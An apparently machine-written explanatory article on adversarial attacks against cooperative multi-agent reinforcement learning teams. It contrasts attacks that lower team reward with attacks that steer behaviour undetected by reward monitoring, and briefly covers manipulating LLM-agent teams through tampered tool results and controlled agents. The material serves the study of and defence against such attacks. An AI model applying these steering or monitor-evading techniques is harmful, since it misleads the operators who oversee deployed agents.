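# Attacks that steer a team of reinforcement learning agents and attacks that only lower its reward

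## Teams of learning agents and the points at which they can be attacked

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents this way to maximise a shared reward. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) lists path planning for drone swarms, voltage control in power grids and traffic signals among its uses.

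Most such agents choose their actions with neural networks, whose output can change sharply when someone makes a small, well-chosen change to the input. An attacker who can do this to a team, or interfere with it in some other way, may have either of two aims. In a reward-degradation attack, the attacker tries to minimise the team's reward. In a targeted-behaviour attack, the attacker tries to make the team behave in a specified way, whatever happens to the reward.

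### A single agent

A small group of warehouse robots is a convenient example of a team of learning agents. Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2020) introduced a simulation of such a group, the Multi-Robot Warehouse, in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, and later work on both cooperation and attacks has used it. The robots move over a grid, find requested shelves, carry them to a workstation where people take out the goods, and return them to an empty place. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) uses floors of 10 by 11 or 10 by 20 cells, with two or four robots.

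The *state* $s$ is the complete situation: the position and direction of every robot, the position of every shelf, and which shelves are requested. An *observation* $o$ is the part of the state that a robot receives, which in the original version of the task is a 3 × 3 patch of the grid. An *action* $a$ is one of five options: move forward, turn left, turn right, load or unload a shelf, or do nothing. The robot's *policy* $\pi(a \mid o)$ gives the probability of each action for each observation. After every step the robot receives a *reward* $r$, which in this task is zero unless it has just delivered a requested shelf.

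The *return* is the sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards usually counting for less:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t .$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a delivery a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. Many methods also train a *critic*, a second network that predicts how much reward will follow a given action in a given situation. If a task has safety rules, its designers can record violations separately as a *safety cost* and train another critic to predict it.

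### From one agent to a team

When several warehouse robots work as a team, they share one reward. *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (2023) distinguishes the cooperative case by its identical reward functions for all agents. The formal name for this case is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. The warehouse simulation credits each delivery to the robot that made it, so experimenters who want a cooperative task pool these credits into one common reward.

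No robot observes the whole state. Each has its own patch of grid and, in many designs, a memory of what it has observed and done so far, its history $h_i$. The *joint policy*, the rule that gives the probability of every combination of actions, is then a product of individual policies:

$$\pi(a_1, \dots, a_n \mid h_1, \dots, h_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i).$$

In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) write the joint policy of the agents under attack as a product of individual policies, each conditioned on that agent's history. Zhu and colleagues use the same product with a local input in place of the history. Four robots with five actions each have 625 possible joint actions, and four separate networks together determine the probability of each. If one robot moves forward with probability 0.9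 and another waits with probability 0.8, the probability that both happen is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

This kind of independence suits the task poorly, because what one robot should do depends on what the others do. Suppose robots A and B face each other from opposite ends of an aisle one cell wide. A does best to enter if B waits and to wait if B enters, because if both enter, they meet in the middle and neither gets through. The action $a_A$ that maximises the predicted return $Q(s, a_A, a_B)$ therefore changes with $a_B$. *Coordination Matters* (2026) measures a symptom of poor coordination in the warehouse simulation by counting cancelled moves, in which a robot requests the cell ahead but is still in its old cell after the simulator resolves the step.

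A and B cannot reliably take turns in the aisle by tossing coins. If each enters with probability one half, both enter a quarter of the time and both wait another quarter. They can take turns reliably only if something in their observations breaks the tie, for instance if both have learned that a robot carrying a shelf goes first. Coordination in such a team therefore depends on what its members observe and on each having learned responses that fit those of the others. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) start from this dependence in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, pointing out that two agents that must intercept a moving target together may fail if each perceives the target in a different place.

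### Training together, acting apart

Agents with separate policies usually learn to coordinate through *centralised training with decentralised execution*, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the dominant approach to cooperative learning. The training algorithm may use any helpful information, including information that no agent will have during execution. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) mentions network parameters, the policies of the other agents and a joint estimate of value. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that this training typically takes place in a simulator, because a simulator can supply the full state.

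In the most common design, a central critic evaluates the whole team's action, $Q(s, a_1, \dots, a_n)$, or the state alone, $V(s)$. Training uses these evaluations to adjust one policy network, or actor, per agent. After training, the critic is no longer used, and each agent draws its action from its own policy, $\pi_i(\cdot \mid o_i)$, which depends only on its own observation. MAPPO, a frequent target in attack studies, works this way. QMIX, another frequent target, has no separate actors. Each agent learns values for its own actions, and during training a central network combines them into a value for the team. In other designs, agents train without information from one another, or a central controller directs them during execution as well as training.

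The split creates a security problem. The robots learn to rely on one another in a simulator where, normally, every partner cooperates and every sensor works as designed. On the warehouse floor, each robot acts on its own inputs, and nothing in the scheme itself compares those inputs across robots. The policies also generally stay fixed after deployment (Li and colleagues assume this explicitly), so the team cannot learn to resist an attack.

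### Where an attacker can reach the team

A survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, groups the targets of attack into environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. In a team, an attacker can also target the messages between agents and the membership of the team.

Most of the literature concerns attacks on observations. An attacker who sits between a robot's sensors and its policy can make a free cell look occupied without changing the warehouse itself. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave this *observation attack* its standard mathematical form for single agents. In their example, a car plans a route from a wrong GPS position and crashes into a wall. Ordinary models of imperfect sensing do not cover this attack because they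 fix the probability of each misreading in advance, whereas an attacker picks the most damaging one. Andam and colleagues compare an attacker who reads the observations before altering them to a man in the middle of a communication line, and one who alters them without reading them to someone spoofing GPS or lidar.

An attacker can also change the action command after the policy has produced it, so that a robot selects "wait" and its wheels turn anyway. The policy's sensitivity to its inputs does not affect this step.

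Some teams exchange messages, which the receiving agents feed into their policies as extra input. A false report that an aisle is clear can then mislead an agent as a false observation would. *Finding the Weakest Link* (2026) is about attacks on such communication. These attacks are not always possible, because many mainstream cooperative algorithms, as Li and colleagues observe, have no communication between agents.

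An attacker can also put their own robot on the floor or hijack one already there. This *adversarial agent* does not tamper with the other robots' sensors and influences them only through where it drives and stops. Li and colleagues give the examples of a malicious worker in a shared computing cluster and a hostile vehicle among automated ones. The attack changes the true state, because the next state depends on both the adversary's action $a^{\alpha}$ and the victims' actions $\mathbf{a}^{\nu}$, through the transition probability $p(s' \mid s, a^{\alpha}, \mathbf{a}^{\nu})$. The victims correctly observe a state that the attacker has partly determined.

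All of these attacks target a team that has finished training. In *poisoning*, the attacker interferes during training by altering the data, rewards or actions from which the agents learn, so the resulting policies are themselves faulty.

### Budgets

An attacker who could replace any observation with any other would make the problem trivial, as Zhang and colleagues remark. They therefore define a set $B(s)$ of false states that the attacker may present when the true state is $s$. The usual choice is

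$$B(s) = \{\hat{s} : \lVert \hat{s} - s \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon\},$$

which lets every number in the observation move by at most $\epsilon$. This limit is one form of *attack budget*.

Values of $\epsilon$ from different papers are not directly comparable, because each is meaningful only relative to the scale of the inputs. Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*, standardise the inputs of a single agent and set $\epsilon = 0.3$, roughly three tenths of a standard deviation for each number. Zhu and colleagues, working with teams, use 0.06 in their main manipulation experiment and 0.08 in a locomotion experiment. The limit also applies to each number separately, so a longer observation allows a larger total change. In Andam and colleagues' version of the warehouse, a robot with a 3 × 3 view receives 71 numbers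 and one with a 7 × 7 view receives 351. If every number changes by $\epsilon$, the observation moves a straight-line distance of about $8.4\epsilon$ in the first case and $18.7\epsilon$ in the second.

Attacks on teams have a further budget, the number $m$ of agents the attacker can reach. The choice of agents also matters. Zhu and colleagues draw them at random so that a lucky choice of victim does not inflate the results, while Andam and colleagues also test a rule for selecting them. A study may also limit the attack to the first $K$ steps of an episode or to a subset of moments.

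### Levels of access

Attackers differ in what they know as well as in what they can change. An attacker with *white-box* access knows the victim's network, including its weights, and can calculate how each input number affects the output. An attacker with *black-box* access sees only the network's inputs and outputs, here the robot's observations and actions. An attacker with *no-box* access sees only the inputs. Yamabe and colleagues define the terms this way, but others use them more loosely. Andam and colleagues apply "black-box" to an attacker who sees observations but not actions, which is no-box access under the definitions above. They also apply it to an attacker who can inject perturbations but cannot read anything.

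The labels "black-box" and "white-box" also do not always specify what an attacker needs beforehand. The adversarial agent of Li and colleagues counts as black-box because the attacker has neither the victims' weights nor their rewards. But the agent learns its behaviour in a simulator with access to the full state, and is limited to its own observations only once deployed. The white-box attack of Zhu and colleagues uses the critic as well as the policies. The robots do not need a critic to work, so an attacker who copied the software from a deployed robot might get the policy but not the critic.

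### How a false observation changes what a fixed policy does

An observation attack leaves the victim's network exactly as it was. What changes is the question put to it. Write $\nu(\hat{s} \mid s)$ for the attacker's rule, the probability of presenting $\hat{s}$ when the truth is $s$. At each step the attacker draws a false state $\hat{s}$ from this rule, within $B(s)$. The victim then draws its action from $\pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})$, as it would if $\hat{s}$ were true, and the environment moves on from the real $s$. Averaging over the attacker's choices gives the *composite policy*, which Yamabe and colleagues write for a single agent as

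$$(\pi \circ \nu)(a \mid s) = \sum_{\hat{s}} \nu(\hat{s} \mid s)\, \pi(a \mid \hat{s}).$$

Suppose robot A enters an aisle with probability 0.9 when the aisle looks clear and 0.05 when it looks occupied. The aisle is occupied, but the attacker's rule makes it look clear to the robot 80% of the time. Under the composite policy, the robot enters with probability $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.73$. Someone who saw only the robot's movements would conclude that it had learned to drive into occupied aisles.

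Under this formula, the composite policy is a weighted average of the victim's existing responses, so it cannot make an action more likely than the most favourable permitted false observation would. If no $\hat{s}$ in $B(s)$ leads the robot to turn left, no observation attack within that budget will make it turn left in state $s$. How far an attacker can push a policy in a given state therefore depends on how much the policy varies among neighbouring observations. *Policy smoothing* reduces this variation by training an agent so that small changes in its observations cause only small changes in its actions.

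For a team, let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of agents whose observations the attacker can alter and $\mathcal{U}$ the rest. With $s^i$ for agent $i$'s local input, Zhu and colleagues write the joint policy that the team actually executes as

$$\tilde{\pi}(\mathbf{a} \mid s) = \prod_{i \in \mathcal{M}} \pi^i(a^i \mid \hat{s}^i) \prod_{j \in \mathcal{U}} \pi^j(a^j \mid s^j).$$

Only the factors in $\mathcal{M}$ change at the moment of attack, but the attack affects the other agents one step later. Robot B correctly observes that robot A is now in the aisle, and B's unaltered policy responds to a situation that would not otherwise have arisen. If an agent has memory, a false observation can keep affecting it after the attacker has stopped, because the observation remains in the agent's history.

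### Where researchers test attacks

Besides the warehouse, a few simulations recur. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, each agent commands one unit in a battle from the video game StarCraft II, and the units often do best by jointly attacking the weakest enemy. The battles that Andam and colleagues selected from the benchmark and its second version range from five a side to 27 against 30. In Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, several agents drive different body parts of one robot as it runs along a corridor, with a safety cost of 1 for every step spent too close to a moving obstacle. In the hand-manipulation task of Safe Multi-Agent Isaac Gym, agents control parts of two robotic hands that must turn objects around, and they incur a cost whenever one particular finger moves beyond its permitted range. In Meta-World, a simulated robot arm performs tasks such as closing a window or opening a drawer.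 A single agent controls the arm, so attacks tested there provide evidence about one agent, not a team. However, many of the tasks come in opposite pairs, which gives an attacker a definite behaviour to aim for, such as making an arm that has learned to close the window open it.

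## Two attack objectives and how they differ

Both kinds of attacker try to change the joint policy $\tilde{\pi}$ that the team executes under attack, but they judge the result differently.

### The objectives as formulas

As before, $\nu$ is the attacker's rule for altering observations. Let $\mathcal{N}$ be the set of such rules that the attack budget permits. If $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ is the reward that the team shares for joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$, its expected return under attack is

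$$J_R(\tilde{\pi}_\nu) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{\pi}_\nu}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\right].$$

A reward-degradation attack solves

$$\min_{\nu \in \mathcal{N}} J_R(\tilde{\pi}_\nu).$$

A targeted-behaviour attack needs a further ingredient, the target joint policy $\pi^\dagger$, and solves

$$\min_{\nu \in \mathcal{N}} D(\tilde{\pi}_\nu, \pi^\dagger),$$

where $D$ is a divergence, a measure of how much two policies differ that is zero when they are identical. Yamabe and colleagues state this objective for a single agent, and the team version simply puts joint policies in place of individual ones. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RAT*, also attack a single agent and use the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In a given state, this is

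$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde{\pi} \,\|\, \pi^\dagger) = \sum_{a} \tilde{\pi}(a) \log \frac{\tilde{\pi}(a)}{\pi^\dagger(a)},$$

which becomes large when the victim often takes an action that the target policy almost never takes.

The second objective does not include the team's reward, so an attacker who achieves it may lower that reward, leave it unchanged, or even raise it if the team had learned its task badly.

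The two objectives are easier to compare when both are rewards. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, give the attacker a reward function $g$ of its own, which may depend on the state, the victim's action and the victim's reward $r$. The attacker then solves

$$\max_{\nu \in \mathcal{N}} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t g(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t, r_t)\right].$$

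If $g = -r$, the attacker minimises the victims' return, which is the first objective. If $g$ is 1 when the victims take the action that $\pi^\dagger$ prescribes and 0 otherwise, the sum is a discounted count of the steps on which they follow $\pi^\dagger$. For a team, this $g$ is 0 unless every agent takes its prescribed action. McMahan and colleagues develop the theory for one victim and note that it also holds for several, because the attacker can treat a team as one victim with a very large set of actions.

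Yamabe and colleagues prove a closer link between divergences and rewards, again for one agent. Their theorem covers divergences that can take the form

$$D(\tilde{\pi}, \pi^\dagger) = \max_{d}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{\pi}}[u(d)] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^\dagger}[v(d)]\Big\}.$$

Here $d$ is a discriminator, a function trained to distinguish the victim's behaviour under attack from the target behaviour, and $u$ and $v$ are fixed functions that turn its output into a score. The attacker cannot influence the second term, which depends only on the target. With the best discriminator, $d_\star$, the attacker reduces the divergence by making $u(d_\star)$ small, so $-u(d_\star)$ can serve as the attacker's reward. This reward is high when the victim's behaviour resembles the target. In practice the attacker keeps retraining the discriminator as the attack improves, so the reward changes during training,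 whereas the count of matching actions uses a fixed rule.

Rewriting return minimisation as divergence minimisation is less exact than the reverse. An attacker could take the team's worst joint policy as $\pi^\dagger$, but a limited budget may put that policy out of reach, and the reachable policy closest to it may not be the one with the lowest return. Reward is therefore the more convenient form for expressing both objectives. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) uses a single objective function for the attacker, which may be either a reward or a divergence.

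### Two robots and two doors

Suppose robots A and B each choose the left or right door once per episode. The team receives a reward of 10 if they choose the same door and 0 otherwise. Both have learned to go left, although going right together would earn the same reward. The last two columns of the table give the attacker's reward $g$ for each aim.

| Door of A | Door of B | Team's reward | $g$ when the aim is a low return | $g$ when the aim is both robots at the right door |
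|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| left | right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| right | left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| right | right | 10 | −10 | 1 |

An attacker who wants a low return needs to change only one robot's behavior. If A goes right while B goes left as usual, the return falls from 10 to 0, and it cannot fall further. Changing B's behavior as well would undo the damage, because the robots would meet at the right-hand door.

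An attacker who wants both robots at the right door has to change both. An attacker who can change only one robot can take away the team's whole reward but cannot steer the team to the right door. Once both robots go right, the team receives 10, as it did before the attack, so an operator who monitored only the return would notice the reward-lowering attack at once but not the steering attack. If the attack works on each robot only some of the time, the steering attacker will also cause some mismatches by accident.

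The return stays at 10 only because both doors give the same reward. Suppose meeting at the right door gives a reward of 6. The attacker who wants both robots there now lowers the return by 40%, while the attacker who wants a low return still causes a mismatch and lowers it to 0. The operator can see that something is wrong but not what, because a reward-degradation attack that succeeded in only 40% of episodes would also bring the average return down to 6. An experimenter who measured only lost reward would rate these two attacks as equally mediocre, although the steering attack put the robots where the attacker wanted them every time.

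### Whether the difference is only one of degree

An attacker that minimises the team's return has the reward function $g = -R$, which is one of the reward functions an attacker might have. One could therefore object that there is only one kind of attack, and that attackers differ only in how they weigh damage against some purpose of their own.

Such mixtures do exist. In the two-door example with equal payoffs, let an attacker give weight $\lambda$ to having both robots at the right door and weight $1 - \lambda$ to damage:

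$$g_\lambda = \lambda \cdot \mathbf{1}\{\text{both right}\} - (1-\lambda)\frac{R}{10}.$$

This attacker scores 0 for a mismatch and $\lambda - (1 - \lambda) = 2\lambda - 1$ when both robots are at the right door. The best attack therefore switches abruptly at $\lambda = 0.5$, even though the weights vary gradually. Below that value, it changes one robot's behavior and leaves the team with no reward. Above it, the best attack changes both robots' behavior and leaves the team with its full reward.

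A more serious difficulty for the objection is that the defender usually knows $R$ and does not know $g$. The defender trained the team on $R$, and can prepare for a reward-degradation attack by simulating the attacker and looking for the policy that does best in the worst case:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{N}} J_R(\tilde{\pi}_\nu).$$

McMahan and colleagues treat this as a zero-sum game, in which whatever the attacker gains the victim loses. Against an attacker with some other purpose, the defender's problem becomes

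$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\nu \in \mathrm{BR}(\pi)} J_R(\tilde{\pi}_\nu),$$

where $\mathrm{BR}(\pi)$ contains the attacker's best responses to $\pi$, meaning the attacks that maximise the expected sum of $g$. Without $g$, the defender cannot work out which attacks those are.

Yamabe and colleagues face the same problem with a different defence. They want to penalise a policy for the extra target reward that the worst attack could gain from it. When the target reward is $-R$, this is an ordinary penalty for losing return under attack. For any other target, the defender does not have the reward function needed to calculate the penalty. Policy smoothing is one way to avoid this, because it limits how much any attack can change the policy's behaviour, whatever the attack's purpose.

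Even a defender who knew $g$ would not be safe if they cared only about the return. Suppose the defender in the two-door example learns that an attacker wants both robots at the right door. The return under that attack is 10, so a defender who only maximises return has no reason to change the policy. They would have to count the behaviour itself as a harm.

The objection is still partly right. A defence that guarantees a return of at least 8 against every attack within a budget also guarantees it against attackers who pursue their own targets within that budget. But the guarantee does not cover how the team earns that return, and two robots at the wrong door would satisfy even a guarantee of 10. A defender can also guess some targets in advance, such as collisions, and train against those. The reply about missing knowledge is strongest for targets that nobody would think to list.

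The Meta-World tasks also show that the victim's reward may be a poor guide to the target behavior. Yamabe and colleagues point out that negating the reward for closing a window does not produce the reward for opening it, because the benchmark's reward functions are relatively complex. An arm that waved about without touching the window would presumably do badly at closing it, which could be enough for an attacker who only wants to lower the reward.

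### Illustrations in the literature

The usual illustrations of steering involve a single agent, and they differ in how much reward the victim loses by reaching the target. Bai and colleagues describe a robot that collects coins in a place that also contains a bomb. An attacker who minimises the return will keep the robot away from the coins, whereas an attacker with a target can make it run into the bomb. If the reward counts only coins, a robot that wanders off harmlessly may score the same as one that hits the bomb, so an attacker who only minimises return has no reason to prefer the bomb. Bai and colleagues conclude that reward is often too generic to express complex safety requirements. Their example depends on the reward leaving out the bomb. If the designer had added a large penalty for touching it, an attacker who minimised return would also steer the robot into it.

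Yamabe and colleagues imagine an automated vehicle that earns more reward for arriving quickly and safely and receives a large penalty for an accident, so a reward-degradation attacker tries to cause an accident. An attacker who wants a specific behaviour might instead slow the vehicle at one crossing to create congestion in a chosen area, or steer it towards a particular shop. A short delay would lower the vehicle's reward, but by far less than a crash. This resembles the version of the two-door example in which the right door gives a reward of 6.

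A second example is a recommendation system that earns reward when users are satisfied. An attacker trying to minimise the return would make the system recommend things that users dislike. An attacker with a commercial interest would rather have it promote certain products or hide others. If users like the promoted products about as much as the ones they replace, the reward will hardly change.

In *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018) describe a delivery vehicle that carries goods from a seaport to a sorting centre until an attacker diverts it to the attacker's own property. They observe that an attacker would find this more appealing than simply making the vehicle fail. They tested the idea on agents that play the video game Pong, giving the attacker a reward of 1 whenever the ball hits the central fifth of the opponent's line. In the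 ordinary game, an agent scores a point when the ball leaves the screen on the opponent's side. A hit in the central fifth would therefore also serve the agent's original goal, but the attacker wants the agent to score in that particular way.

### A chosen state and a higher safety cost

Some attackers want more than a low return but do not specify a whole policy. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) introduced the "enchanting attack", which lures a single agent to a chosen state within a fixed number of steps. The attacker plans a sequence of actions that leads to the state, then alters each observation so that the agent takes the next planned action. The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time against agents playing Atari video games. This objective specifies only the state the agent should reach, not the route. Tretschk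 and colleagues note that an attacker's reward can encode such a state, for example by giving 1 on arrival, and can also express goals that cannot be described by a single state.

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively*, apply a similar formula to teams. At each step, their attacker looks for the change in the observations that minimises

$$d(\hat{s}_{t+1}, s_{\mathrm{fail}}),$$

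the distance between the next state that a learned model predicts and a "targeted failure state". The formula would work with any state the attacker cared to choose. However, Pham and colleagues select the failure state for its low reward, in one version by taking the state that followed the lowest reward in their recorded data, and they measure success by how much reward the team loses. The chosen state is a means of degrading reward.

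Raising safety cost is another intermediate aim. Here the attacker wants the team to break its safety rules and does not mind how. Zhu and colleagues, who attack teams, write the objective as

$$\max_{\nu \in \mathcal{N}} J_C(\tilde{\pi}_\nu) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_R(\tilde{\pi}_\nu) \ge J_R(\pi) - \eta_R,$$

where $J_C$ is the expected discounted safety cost, summed over all agents, and $\eta_R$ is the largest loss of return that the attacker will accept. This is almost the opposite of a reward-degradation attack, because the attacker now tries to keep the return up.

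In the door example, suppose that people walk behind the right door and that each robot going through it adds 1 to the safety cost. One robot at the right door gives a cost of 1 and a return of 0, while both robots there give a cost of 2 and a return of 10. The attacker will therefore send both, as would the attacker who wanted them there from the start. If meeting at the right door gives a return of only 6, the attacker will send both there only when $\eta_R$ is at least 4.

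The defender can also know more about a safety-cost attacker's goal than about the goals of other attackers with purposes of their own. The team's designers wrote the safety rules, so they can calculate the cost and simulate an attacker who tries to raise it. The argument that the defender does not know the attacker's reward is therefore much weaker in this case.

### Three meanings of "targeted"

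Authors use the word "targeted" in several senses. In the oldest, the attacker chooses the action an agent will take. Tretschk and colleagues trace this usage to attacks on classifiers, where a non-targeted attack causes any change in the prediction and a targeted attack produces a specific one. For a learning agent, the equivalent of a specific prediction is a specific action. *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack of this kind on one member of a StarCraft team. The attacker first trains a policy to find the action by that member that would reduce the team's reward most, then alters the member's observation until it selects that action. The attack reduced the team's reward from 20 to 9.4 and its win rate from 98.9% to zero.

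Each action in that attack has a target, but the attack as a whole aims to lower reward. The same is true of Li and colleagues' adversarial agent, which pushes each teammate towards a "target action" that a separate learning agent has picked as the worst for the team. Zhu and colleagues also compute target actions for the agents they attack, but do so to raise safety cost. An attacker can therefore use target actions to pursue any of the objectives.

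"Targeted" can also mean that the attacker chooses which agents to attack. Andam and colleagues run experiments on "targeted attacks" that alter the observations of only some members of the team. A network predicts each agent's observation from those of its teammates, and the attacker picks the agents whose observations the network predicts best. Andam and colleagues measure success by how far the team's return drops, and the attacker does not aim for any particular behaviour.

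The attacker chooses a behaviour only in the third sense. Bai and colleagues and Yamabe and colleagues use the word this way, which corresponds to minimising the divergence from $\pi^\dagger$. Since the label is ambiguous, the best guide to an attack's objective is the quantity reported as its measure of success.

By that test, most attacks on trained teams have aimed at reward. Zhu and colleagues say the same of the attacks that preceded theirs. Andam and colleagues build the difference into their classification, in which attackers who interfere with training want the team to learn a target policy and attackers who strike after deployment want to degrade its performance. This split roughly fits the work on teams, but there is no technical reason for it. Tretschk and colleagues, Bai and colleagues, and Yamabe and colleagues all steer single agents that have finished training.

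### Teams of language models

The same two aims appear in attacks on teams of language models, which work together by exchanging text. In *Evo-Attacker* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker alters the results that one agent receives from tools such as web search, and maximises the probability that the team's task fails in any way, whether through a wrong answer or a program that does not compile. *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who controls some of the agents in a discussion and wants the final majority vote to produce a wrong answer chosen in advance. It therefore reports two success rates, one for the team and one for the attacker. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a team built on the model Qwen-Plus answered 72% of questions correctly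 under a coordinated attack and gave the attacker's answer to 24.25%. The remaining 3.75% would count as successes only for an attacker who wanted any failure. Unlike the two robots sent to the right door, a team that gives the attacker's answer has always failed at its own task too, so anyone who can check its answers will notice.

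## How attacks that lower a team's reward work

An attacker who alters observations to lower a team's return needs to know which action would harm the team and which false observation would make an agent choose that action. The earliest attack on a cooperative team worked these out in two separate steps. Later attacks change or drop one of the steps, and they differ most in what the attacker uses to judge harm.

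### Finding a harmful action and then inducing it

In 2020, Lin and colleagues carried out what they describe as the first study of attacks on cooperative learning agents. They used QMIX to train a StarCraft team of two Stalkers and three Zealots, which then fought an identical enemy team. The attacker could alter the observations of one Stalker, chosen in advance. A perfect game earned the team a reward of 20.

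The attacker could simply look up the Stalker's worst action in QMIX's central value network. Lin and colleagues argue that this is unreliable, because training fits the network to agents that choose well and its estimates are poor when one of them chooses badly. They instead hold the other four policies fixed, treat them as part of the environment, and train a new policy for the victim with the goal reversed:

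$$\min_{\pi^v} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t^v, \mathbf{a}_t^{-v})\right],$$

where $a_t^v$ is the victim's action and $\mathbf{a}_t^{-v}$ are the actions of its teammates. The attacker does not need anyone's weights for this step, but does have to run the team many times and see its reward.

To test the first step alone, Lin and colleagues let different rules control the Stalker directly for 500 games each. The trained policy reduced the reward to 9.39 and the win rate to zero. Always taking the action that the Stalker's own network valued least gave a reward of 10.52 and a win rate of 1%, and following the central network's choice gave 10.58 and 1.4%. Random actions gave 11.10 and 3.4%, so they caused more than four fifths of the drop in reward that the trained policy caused. Five units fighting an equal enemy can hardly spare one, so this battle is not a demanding test of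 how well an attacker picks actions.

The second step requires white-box access to the victim. The Stalker's observation consists of 96 numbers between −1 and 1. Changing just one of them, such as the unit's health, tends to move the values of all actions in the same direction. The attack therefore searches for pairs of numbers that together raise the value of the target action and lower the others. It repeats this, with larger steps if small ones fail, until the target action has the highest value. The best version of the attack lowered the reward by 10.62, nearly as much as direct control of the Stalker, which lowered it by 10.65. The changes to the observation added up to 8.33 on average, a total that cannot be compared with a limit $\epsilon$ on each number.

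The two steps can also work against each other. With a small fixed step size, aiming for the action that the Stalker itself valued least left the team with a 2% win rate, while aiming for the more harmful actions from the trained policy left it with 83%. Lin and colleagues observe that the search sometimes fails when the victim values the target action far below the action it values most, and they add a penalty for this gap to the first step. The penalty reduced the average change needed from 9.01 to 8.33, but the win rate with the small step size was still 81%. The gap cannot be the whole explanation, because the least-valued action has the largest gap and aiming for it still lowered the win rate to 2%.

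### Choosing the victim and the moment

Lin and colleagues chose the victim in advance because an intruder may gain access to only one machine. An attacker who can reach any agent, one at a time, can make the choice of victim part of the attack. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called AdapAM. At every step, the attacker's policy picks an agent, then a harmful action for it, and receives the negative of the team's reward. Choosing the agent first makes the search easier than choosing among all pairs of agents and actions, of which there would be 20 for four warehouse robots with five actions each.

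AdapAM also replaces the white-box second step. Chen and colleagues train proxy networks to imitate the team's recorded responses to its observations, then use the proxies' gradients to compute a false observation that should make the real agent take the chosen action.

They call the setting strictly black-box, and the attacker does see only observations and actions during the attack. While preparing the attack, however, the attacker learns from the team's reward and can override the victims' actions, as a driver can take the wheel of an automated car. Andam and colleagues therefore list access to the rewards and the environment among the method's requirements.

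In a StarCraft battle with nine units a side, AdapAM reduced the team's reward from 20 to 9.02 and its win rate from 100% to zero. When Chen and colleagues ran the 2020 attack, which always targets the same agent, in the same battle, the team still won 25% of the time. Attacking one agent at a time is less effective in large teams. With 27 units against 30, AdapAM reduced the win rate from 94% to only 28%. Another attack, which altered all 27 agents' observations at once and changed each by about twice as much, reduced it only slightly further, to 23%.

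Choosing a new victim at each step does not by itself take account of how teammates react. In StarCraft, when one unit is in trouble, others may heal it or move in front of it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, designed an attack around this response. It strikes one randomly chosen agent and then, for the next few steps, the teammates most likely to help. For every agent $i$ under attack, the attacker replaces the action with

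$$\tilde{a}_t^i = \arg\min_{a} Q^{tot}(s_t, a, \mathbf{a}_t^{-i}),$$

the one to which the team's central value network gives the lowest value. Because the attacker replaces actions directly, there is no second step.

The attacker uses the value networks to predict which teammates will help, before any of them has moved. It calculates how much the initial strike lowers $Q^{tot}$, then estimates how each teammate's action values would shift in response to that loss, using the same procedure that assigns credit to individual agents during training. It converts the old and new values into probabilities and selects the $m$ teammates for whom the two distributions differ most.

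The attacker also uses predictions to choose when to attack. A network trained on recorded play forecasts the next states, and the attacker adds up the expected fall in $Q^{tot}$ over the first step of the attack and its follow-up steps. It compares starting times within a 20-step window and favours those with the largest total. If an episode allows $K_{WP}$ attacks with $t_{WP}$ follow-up steps each, the budget is $K_{WP}(t_{WP}+1)$ steps, so two attacks with three follow-up steps each use eight.

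All of this requires the full state, the team's value networks and control over several agents' actions, far more than AdapAM needs once deployed. Lee, Hwang and colleagues found that even teams trained to resist earlier attacks were highly susceptible. However, their attack estimates harm using the network that Lin and colleagues had rejected as unreliable for bad actions.

### Altering observations and actions together

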